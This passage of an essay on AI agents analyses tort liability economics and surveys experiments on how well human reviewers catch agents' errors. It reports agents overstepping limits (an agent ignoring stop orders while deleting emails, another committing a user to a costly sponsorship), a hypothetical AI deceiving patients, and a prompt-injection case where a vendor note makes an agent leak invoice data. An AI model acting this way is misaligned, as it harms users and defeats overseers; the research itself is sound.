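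Congress might also weaken the liability that already exists. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a broader AI bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, that could include AB 316. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states keep stronger protections. This difference matters to a policy that relies on lawsuits, because negligence and most product liability in the United States are governed by state law.

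## What economic theory predicts about liability and checkpoints

Even if Congress settled who must pay for an agent's mistakes, each company would still decide how closely to supervise the agent. A company that wants to keep its costs down will compare the cost of supervision with the damages it expects to avoid by supervising. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, and their results help show which human checkpoints companies would keep under liability.

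### How carefully and how much

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) distinguishes how carefully people do something dangerous from how much of it they do. A driver's speed and attention are matters of care, while miles driven measure the level of activity. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, so every extra mile adds to the risk.

Under negligence, a driver who takes reasonable care owes nothing after an accident. Drivers therefore have a reason to drive carefully but no reason to drive less. Under strict liability, they pay for every pedestrian they injure, so they have a reason to skip trips that are worth less to them than the expected cost to other people. Strictly liable businesses would raise their prices to cover accidents, so taxi fares would go up and passengers would take fewer rides.

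Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) gives the mathematics. Suppose a driver spends x on care for each trip, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and an accident does harm H. The trip's cost to society is x + p(x)H, and x* is the level of care that minimizes it. If courts demand x* and judge it accurately, drivers will choose x* under both strict liability and negligence, but they will make more trips under negligence. Under strict liability, a driver stops when the benefit of one more trip falls to x* + p(x*)H. Under negligence, the driver continues until it falls to x*, because someone else bears the expected harm, p(x*)H.

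When a company uses an AI agent, its activity level is the number of jobs it gives the agent, and a checkpoint before payments is a form of care. Suppose each run of an invoice agent saves the company $30 after it pays for every reasonable precaution, but still does an average of $40 of harm to strangers. Under negligence, the company gains $30 a run and will use the agent as much as it can. Under strict liability, it loses $10 a run, so it will return the work to its staff or to separate components, provided these do less harm.

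Negligence covers only behaviour that a court can observe and judge. Shavell's example of something a court usually can't assess is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Similarly, a court may struggle to tell whether a clerk read an AI agent's payment before approving it, because the log records only the approval and perhaps how long the screen was open. Negligence therefore gives the company a reason to require the clerk's approval, while strict liability also gives it a reason to make sure the clerk reads the payment first.

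Negligence law mostly does not cover the decision to use an agent at all. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that victims must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that under current American law, not deploying the system does not count. A victim can easily present a confirmation prompt before a deletion as a precaution, but replacing the agent with small components and a person between them is closer to not deploying it. Negligence law can therefore encourage individual checkpoints, but only strict liability does much to influence the choice between an agent and modular deployment.

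Courts, however, generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting with dynamite. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, objects to the requirement that the activity be uncommon. Agents illustrate the problem, because they might count as uncommon for a few years and then stop just when companies were running the most of them. An invoice agent might never be subject to strict liability, because the American doctrine, as Weil quotes it, requires a "highly significant risk of physical harm".

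### When a checkpoint is worth its cost

A checkpoint is a precaution that a company either has or lacks. In Shavell's model, a precaution that lowers the probability of harm from p to p′ is worth its cost R if R is less than (p − p′)H. If human review prevents a share c of the harms, then p − p′ equals c × p. A company that thinks only of its own costs will also consider q, the chance that it will have to pay for the harm. It keeps the checkpoint if

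q × c × p × H > R

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to process a batch of invoices, and one batch in 1,000 ends in a serious loss for somebody outside the company, so p is 0.001. A clerk who costs $60 an hour could spend a minute reviewing each step, which would cost $100 per batch and prevent half of the losses. The clerk could instead review only the most dangerous step, such as a change to a supplier's bank details, which would cost $1 and prevent a quarter of the losses.

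| What the clerk reviews | Cost per batch | Size of the loss | Average harm prevented per batch | The company keeps the review if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps | $100 | $50,000 | $25 | Never |
| All 100 steps | $100 | $500,000 | $250 | q exceeds 0.4 |
| One dangerous step | $1 | $50,000 | $12.50 | q exceeds 0.08 |
| One dangerous step | $1 | $500,000 | $125 | q exceeds 0.008 |

If the loss were $50,000, the company would not review every step even if it were certain to pay for all the harm, because it would spend $100 to save $25. Society would not gain from the full review either. Damages equal to the harm give a company no reason to take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. Anyone who wants modular deployment for another reason, such as giving AI fewer chances to pursue its own aims, would need a different kind of law or much larger damages.

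With a $500,000 loss, full review looks more realistic, but the threshold of 0.4 applies to a company that would otherwise review nothing. A company that already reviews the dangerous step would have to spend another $99 to prevent a further quarter of the losses, worth $125, so it would do so only if q exceeded 0.79. Given the obstacles the florist faced in suing over her deleted folder, few victims have that good a chance of being paid.

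Liability therefore tends to keep a few checks at dangerous steps and leave the rest of the work to the agent. It would produce modular deployment throughout only if losses were very large or frequent, review were cheap, and victims nearly always won their claims. Review may also cost more than the clerk's wages. In the three-step example from Demirer and colleagues, one badly placed check broke the chain of AI steps and erased the whole saving.

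*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay that, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. If confirming a financial commitment takes time he values at €1, the check is worthwhile even if it would prevent a €4,000 bill on only about one such night in 4,000. Staying awake to read all the agent's messages would not be worthwhile. Yao proposes that courts search the agent's log for the point where it departed from what the user had authorised. In this case, that point was the agent's promise to pay.

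### How the legal rule changes the calculation

The formula applies to strict liability, under which the company still pays for losses that the clerk misses. Under negligence, a company owes nothing if it has every checkpoint the court expects, but may owe the whole loss if it leaves one out. This gives it a stronger incentive to include those checkpoints. If a court considered reviewing all 100 steps to be reasonable care in the $500,000 case, the company would choose that over the single check once q exceeded about 0.26, rather than 0.79 under strict liability.

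That advantage shrinks if the victim must prove that the missing review would have prevented the loss. Courts traditionally ask whether this is more than 50% likely. On the statistics alone, a check that prevents a quarter of losses fails that test, because it would probably have missed any particular loss. A company could then leave out a check that costs $1 and prevents $12.50 of harm, and never pay for the losses. Shavell describes an alternative that courts have sometimes used, in which the defendant pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the loss. Here the company would pay a quarter of each loss, which restores its incentive to include the check. The details of a case can also help the victim. If the approval screen would have shown a new account at a foreign bank, a court might infer that the clerk would have stopped the payment.

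Vague standards can lead companies to add checkpoints. Shavell shows that a company unsure what a court will demand often takes more care than is worthwhile, because a little extra spending lowers the risk of a large judgment. Some of that spending may do more for the company's legal defence than for safety. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, points out that developers of medical AI can design both the system's recommendations and the record on which their future liability depends. A box marked "reviewed by a physician" creates evidence of supervision even if the physician adds nothing.

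### Poor defendants, hidden harms and contracts

A company cannot pay more than it owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. To a company with $100,000 in assets, a $500,000 loss is no worse than a $100,000 one. Full review would save this company at most $50 per batch, so it would never spend $100 on it. The single check would save up to $25, and the company would keep it if q exceeded 0.04. As a company's assets fall, it therefore loses its incentive for expensive supervision well before its incentive for cheap checks.

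Even the largest developers could not pay for a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. It can choose between three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected total cost under strict liability | Society's expected total cost |
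|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so the basic programme is cheapest for it. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would encourage both better programmes, because a developer that took reasonable care would keep its assets. On these figures, the developer has a financial reason to choose the advanced programme if courts accept it as reasonable, since $50 million is less than $60 million. If courts insisted on the comprehensive programme, a developer interested only in money would stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

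Many victims never sue. A job applicant may not know that an agent rejected her, and a supplier whom an agent underpaid by $300 is unlikely to hire a lawyer. In Shavell's example, spending $1 on care would almost certainly prevent a $100 loss, but suing over the loss costs $200. The victim therefore won't sue, which leaves the injurer with no reason to spend the $1. Agents that make many small mistakes could do a lot of harm this way.

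Companies can also lower q by keeping poor records. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. That is a serious drawback when the developers know more about those risks than anyone else.

Contracts can shift the loss to a company that cannot prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's work to the many firms behind an agent and argues that any firm able to reduce the harm will invest too little in doing so if it faces no liability. The person who approves the last step may have to answer for an error that began in the agent's memory, while the memory's designer does not. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, see more use for contracts. Developers cannot anticipate everything customers will do with an agent,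 so the two sides may need to divide the risk by contract, once the law is clear about who bears it by default.

The effect on checkpoints depends on who bears the loss. A contract that moves the loss from the developer to the deployer may produce more checkpoints if the deployer can pay, because the deployer often chooses them. Splitting the loss weakens both parties' incentive to prevent it. If the hotel and its software supplier each had to pay half of a $500,000 loss regardless of fault, full review would save the hotel at most $125 per batch instead of $250. The hotel would then prefer full review to none only if q exceeded 0.8.

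Customers who bear losses themselves can press developers for safer agents, but only if they can tell which agents are safer. Shavell gives the example of restaurants. If diners know only the average risk of food poisoning, a cleaner restaurant cannot charge more, so it has no commercial reason to be cleaner. Companies that cannot compare agents' error rates are in the same position as those diners. A stranger like the florist cannot press developers in this way, because she did not choose the agent.

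### Larger damages, taxes and compulsory insurance

If harms are hard to trace, courts could multiply the damages. A company that pays for only one harm in ten would face the right incentive if it paid ten times the loss for that one. Ramakrishnan would instead make cases easier to win. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or deliberate wrong, the victim could put the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. This would raise q while letting a careful developer defend itself.

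Shavell considers several remedies for companies that cannot pay, including criminal penalties, minimum assets and liability for a richer company that has some control over the one that caused the harm. Another is a tax equal to the expected harm. In the $50,000 example, an unsupervised batch does an average of $50 of harm, and the single check reduces this to $37.50. If the tax fell by the same amount, the company would save $12.50 in tax by spending $1 on the check, even if no victim could trace the loss and the company could not pay $50,000. The tax would not justify full review, and the government would have to estimate the risk of each kind of agent.

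Weil favours compulsory insurance. Companies that train or deploy advanced AI would need liability cover that increased with the system's dangerous capabilities, and could go ahead only if an insurer would sell them a policy they could afford. This would work much like a licence, with the insurer as the certifier. It would support checkpoints if insurers could see which companies had them and charged those companies less. But Shavell warns that compulsory cover can reduce care if insurers cannot observe precautions, because the insured company no longer risks its own money.

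Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to combining strict liability with insurance because it would duplicate cover that many potential victims already have. The extra insurance costs could leave them worse off even if AI became somewhat safer. This objection is weaker for catastrophes, which ordinary policies would not cover in full.

### Weil's damages for uninsurable risks

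No company or insurer could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting some of that liability in advance. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that revealed the same kind of danger, the developer or deployer would owe punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

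Weil's example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces patients, and some of them fall ill. The patients can sue for their injuries, but the case also shows that the developer released a system it could not control. The next such system might do something far worse. Weil calculates each patient's punitive damages, S, as

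S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. C_P is the patient's loss, and C_T is the total expected loss that courts could compensate. E_P measures how far precautions against the patient's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they would cut the risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure across all the harms that courts could compensate.

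Suppose the system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe worth $1,000 trillion, so that the expected loss, N, is $1 billion. A patient who suffered $2 million of an expected $20 million in compensable losses would receive $100 million in punitive damages if the injury was as closely related to the catastrophic risk as the average injury, and $50 million if it was only half as closely related. A developer could not escape these payments by preventing most of the small injuries, because the remaining victims would divide the same N.

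Weil suggests estimating N by testing for signs of danger such as tool use, pursuit of long-term goals and resistance to shutdown. A developer that confined its model to short tasks under human direction would probably have a lower N. This proposal therefore gives developers of the most powerful systems the clearest reason of any liability proposal to prefer modular deployment. It would hardly affect a hotel's decision about who approves invoices, because an invoice agent adds little to the risk of a catastrophe.

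The proposal depends on small accidents happening before large ones. In replies to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that it would deter poorly if developers expected few small accidents. A developer might also eliminate the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely, in which case nobody could bring a claim.

N is also hard to estimate, since experts disagree widely about catastrophic risk. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil calls this a "formidable epistemic challenge" but argues that it is not unique to liability. That is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, although a regulator can require a precaution without quantifying the risk exactly. American courts also require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change this but considers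 legislation more likely.

### How liability could increase autonomy

Human reviewers can also cause harm by overruling an agent that was right, a possibility the analysis so far has left out. Suppose an agent makes ten harmful errors in 10,000 decisions. A reviewer catches five of them but turns two good decisions into harmful ones, so review prevents three harms overall. A better agent makes only two harmful errors in the same number of decisions. The reviewer catches one and still spoils two good decisions, so review causes one more harm than it prevents.

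At that point, a court applying negligence law would have no reason to expect a checkpoint, and might consider one careless. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that human oversight will remain essential only while people are at least competitive at the task, including monitoring. It notes that some commentators already want the law to remove people from certain decisions because human oversight creates more problems than it solves.

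Better agents weaken the case for checkpoints even before they outperform people. If the chance of a $50,000 loss falls from one batch in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the single check prevents $1.25 of harm instead of $12.50. The company will keep it only if q exceeds 0.8, up from 0.08. Larger losses would still justify the check, so companies would keep it longest for actions where mistakes are most expensive.

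Professional standards could produce an awkward intermediate stage in which human checkpoints remain but prevent less harm. Blycha and colleagues cite rules on lawyers' competence and on monitoring patients under anaesthetic, and argue that professionals are increasingly expected under such standards to use the available tools while remaining responsible for the outcome. A doctor in that position has a strong reason to follow the machine, because she would have to explain why she overruled correct advice but could point to accepted practice if she followed wrong advice.

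Companies may also automate because the law holds them responsible for employees more readily than for software, as the florist's case showed. Oxford Law Blogs (2019) describes the same gap in liability for corporate wrongs such as price fixing, which usually require proof of a state of mind.

For ordinary losses, this gap can outweigh the cost of an agent's extra mistakes. Suppose a careless clerk causes a $50,000 loss once in every 2,000 batches and the employer always has to pay, which costs it an average of $25 per batch. An agent causes such losses twice as often, but victims recover damages in only three cases out of ten, so the company pays an average of $15 per batch. The company therefore saves on both damages and wages by using the agent, even though the agent causes more harm.

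Strict liability for agents would remove that advantage, but it could also keep people in jobs that agents do more safely. An agent that caused the same loss only once in 4,000 batches would cost a strictly liable company $12.50 per batch. If its employees caused twice as many losses despite taking reasonable care, the company would owe nothing for those losses under negligence. It would keep the employees whenever the agent saved less than $12.50 per batch in other costs. A legislature could use this difference in liability to limit agents' autonomy, but it would have to accept more accidents.

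## Experiments on whether human overseers catch errors

The value of a checkpoint depends partly on c, the share of harms that the reviewer prevents. The invoice example assumed values of 25% and 50% for c, but experiments give some idea of how often people catch an AI system's errors. A mandatory checkpoint limits an agent only if the reviewer can recognise a bad action and is willing to refuse it.

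### Automation bias, vigilance and skill

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes in clinical terms. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. A clerk commits the first error by approving an invoice when the delivery note shows a shortage, and the second by never opening an invoice that the agent did not flag. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to help overseers remain aware of this bias, but awareness does not always remove it.

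Reviewers' attention can also fade when they watch for something that rarely happens. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Parasuraman and Riley (1997) on this decline, which is most serious when a person only monitors a system and steps in for exceptions. Over a longer period, reviewers may lose skill. A clerk who has not matched an invoice by hand for two years may no longer recognise a suspicious one.

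To measure automation bias, researchers plant errors in the AI's output and count how many of those errors people catch. They also have to count how many correct outputs people reject, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. Measuring vigilance requires long or repeated sessions, and measuring changes in skill requires testing the same people without AI before and after they use it.

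The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

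This comparison combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals that separates the two. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while incorrect advice reduced the professionals' accuracy below their baseline. Seeing the AI's answer may therefore make a reviewer worse at spotting its mistakes.

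### The record before AI agents

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) is the best-known critique of oversight rules. Green compared what such policies expect of people with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that the "vast majority" of that research suggests people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. He also argued that the policies could do harm by making officials feel safe adopting flawed algorithms and by making the vendors and policymakers responsible for those algorithms less accountable.

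Some later evidence supports Green's doubts about where people intervene. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. A reviewer who changes some of an agent's decisions may therefore not be changing the ones that need correcting.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, comparing people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by a little under a quarter of the typical spread of individual scores (Hedges' g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07). *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a successor that uses AI agents to find and add new studies, reports a g of -0.35.

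These averages compare the human-AI combination with whichever of the two does better alone, so adding a person can improve on the AI's results and still count as a loss. Suppose an AI system gets 80% of cases right, a person gets 90%, and the two together get 88%. The meta-analysis counts this as a loss because the person does better alone. But a legislator deciding whether to require a human checkpoint would compare the 88% with the AI's 80% and count it as a gain.

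Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI working together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when it outperformed people. The evidence for requiring human approval is therefore strongest in jobs that people still do better than agents.

### Checking finished work

Most of these earlier experiments tested people who received a prediction or recommendation. An agent may instead complete many steps before handing over a finished product. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents while the agents are working, because reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch errors and developers cannot list every possible failure in advance.

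*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 36 people who knew at least basic Python reviewed a coding agent's output. Each person completed six short programming tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed a set of automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a requirement or failed on an unusual input. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

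Without a human reviewer, every silent defect would have gone through. Participants fixed 28 of the 71, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. An employer that wanted effective reviewers would have to pay for expertise and time, and could not rely on the reviewers' confidence in their work.

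Reviewers may still miss an agent's errors when they have a record of its steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. In the first, employees of a large technology company could inspect every step, including screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve attempts that ran to completion gave a wrong answer.

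The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it (g = -0.65), but their accuracy barely improved (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (g = 0.85). Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. The groups were too small to measure these effects precisely, but the results give regulators reason not to treat a detailed log as proof of effective oversight.

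### Approving the next action

A checkpoint before an action is closer to what a law would require, and people do somewhat better at it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example of how it can fail. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Malicious text hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the approval request gives the user no reason to refuse.

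The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. They divided the volunteers equally among four versions of the approval screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
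| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed the reviewer that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but the reviewer still had to compare this with the instructions. In the formula for a checkpoint's value, c rose from 0.45 with the plain prompt to 0.76 with this screen. Most of that gain came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain, because the plausible effects ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Reviewers with either of the last two screens approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

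In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans who did not work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

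The group's judgement was probably better than that figure suggests. Thirty of its 34 members let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few travellers would mind. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68%. Still, 12 of the 34 approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, an irreversible act outside the task.

An agent can also protect its supervisor from some mistakes. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did 16 tasks on web pages that could contain manipulative designs, eight alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator agent. Hossain and colleagues report that this line of research found that overseeing an agent helped people avoid manipulation but narrowed their attention and increased their mental load.

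### Doctors and court reviewers

Professional training does not remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

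Doctors who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those who received the flawed ones. The error-free group listed the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. Consulting the AI was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the effect of bad advice but cannot show whether doctors should use AI at all.

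The most encouraging result comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, which receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt collection cases. A creditor can ask for a default judgment when the person sued over a debt does not respond. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the court's judges and attorneys on an AI assistant that checks each case against seven legal requirements. For each recommendation, the assistant quotes the relevant passage and links to the page it came from.

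The researchers trained 66 law students and had each review 12 real cases, with or without the assistant. Those with it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. They also caught 94% of the requests for more money than the creditor's complaint allowed, compared with 61% without it. Participants caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but relied on some.

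People with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, by one to three points, and less accurate on the seventh, by two points. None of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that AI can help a human reviewer than that a human reviewer adds much to AI. It also shows that people can use AI without simply copying its mistakes, at least when they can check a claim by reading one highlighted sentence.

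### Which checkpoint designs help

Yan found little sign that asking people less often keeps them attentive over a short session. In a second group, an AI model reviewed the 18 actions first, allowed eight and referred ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the seven, a slightly smaller share than people who had to review every action. A day of 18 requests may be too short for fatigue to matter, so asking less often could help more when someone faces hundreds.

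A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The group's overall blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided every action from the start, although Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, which makes the comparison less reliable. The "never" rules, however, blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered. This suggests that a law could protect people better by banning a few agent actions outright than by requiring a person's consent to them.

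*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. The court assistant met that condition because a reviewer could compare a date with a highlighted sentence instead of searching about 55 pages. A long account of an agent's reasoning usually doesn't make checking the answer easier than solving the problem.

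Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept the AI's answer, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. At a checkpoint, a clerk could therefore enter the amount due before seeing the agent's figure.

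Forcing has drawbacks, though. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which the interventions that most reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias when participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. A company that had to use forcing would also lose much of the time its agent saves, because the clerk would be redoing part of the work.

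Employers could plant errors to keep reviewers alert, much as airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The closest evidence on agents comes from the programming experiment. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If the effect fades that fast, employers would have to plant errors very often, but the second figure comes from just six people. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Either feedback or practice may have helped.

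Some of the best results come from experiments that add a second AI reviewer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with ChatGPT recommendations and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light colour based on ratings by three other AI models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. Because these doctors received both aids together, it is unclear which one helped.

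Software can also block actions itself. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could stop actions without asking anyone, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. In Yan's experiment, people approved 46% of the excessive actions that the AI reviewer had referred to them, so letting the AI refuse would have prevented more of them, but it would also have blocked three actions that the user's tasks required. Such monitors may serve a law better than human approval if its only aim is to prevent harm, but replacing the human approver with a monitor defeats the aim of keeping decisions with people.

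### Whether weak oversight is better than none

Critics of mandatory oversight argue that a legal requirement leads others to assume that human overseers catch nearly all errors, when they catch only some. A regulator may allow a riskier agent because a person approves its actions, and the developer may test it less. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe an "illusion of accountability" when interfaces summarise an agent's steps without making errors easy to find. The person who clicked "approve" may then be blamed for a mistake they had little chance of noticing on the screen.

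Defenders answer that these are failures of design. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), whether people catch errors depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The experiments give this view considerable support. Better information more than halved unsafe approvals in the study with four screens, and citations made law students faster and more accurate. But even the worst of the four screens would satisfy a statute that merely requires "human approval". To secure better review, legislators would have to specify what the reviewer sees or, more simply, require companies to test their own reviewers with planted errors and report how many the reviewers catch.

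A checkpoint can also help when the reviewer misses errors, because it slows the agent down. Yan recounts the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A checkpoint built into the software, rather than into the agent's instructions, would have delayed the first deletion. Even when a reviewer approves an action carelessly, the delay can give a customer, a bank or a colleague time to notice a problem before the agent acts again.

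Slow review also limits how many actions an agent can take. With the best screen in Hossain's experiment, the median decision took 33 seconds, so one reviewer could approve about 108 actions an hour. A company that wanted ten times as many would have to hire more reviewers or require fewer approvals. Mandatory approval therefore caps autonomy even if reviewers catch only a modest share of errors. The cap rises when reviewers hurry, however. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action when they had to approve all 18, a rate of more than 450 an hour. A legal minimum delay would keep the agent slow, but it could not ensure that reviewers read what they approve.

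### Months of routine approval

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most empirical work on overseeing AI consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in real settings. The most important difference between the two is probably how often errors occur. Half the requests in Hossain's experiment were unsafe. If only one in 1,000 were, reviewers who behaved as they did with the best screen would refuse about 142 of the 999 legitimate actions and have a three-in-four chance of stopping the unsafe one. No accounts department would tolerate that many refusals for long, so its clerks would learn to refuse less and would probably catch fewer unsafe actions.

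An AI's long runs of success also change how people work. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The researchers' experiment lasted only six tasks, and Yan's sessions took about 11 minutes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls it "non-trivial" to help human judges when they know the AI is correct most of the time. Office reviewers face that situation every day, while colleagues wait and a manager counts completed approvals.

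Worledge and colleagues studied the review of creditors' requests for judgment in Los Angeles, where court attorneys had an average of about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements per case. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers examined, although six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. Unassisted law students, who had up to ten minutes and a checklist, rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. No AI agent had prepared the creditors' papers, so automation bias did not cause the court's errors. Too many cases and too little time can make legal review a formality even when no software is involved.

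People can also perform worse in laboratory experiments than they would at work. Volunteers do not know the suppliers, cannot phone a colleague and lose nothing if a simulated payment goes wrong. *Better Together?* (2025), a multi-year randomised evaluation in a child protection agency, found that support from an algorithm helped workers take in new information about families. But those workers were making decisions with an algorithm's help, which keeps a person more involved than approving what an agent has already decided. The study also does not establish how the tool affects workers' competence in the long run.

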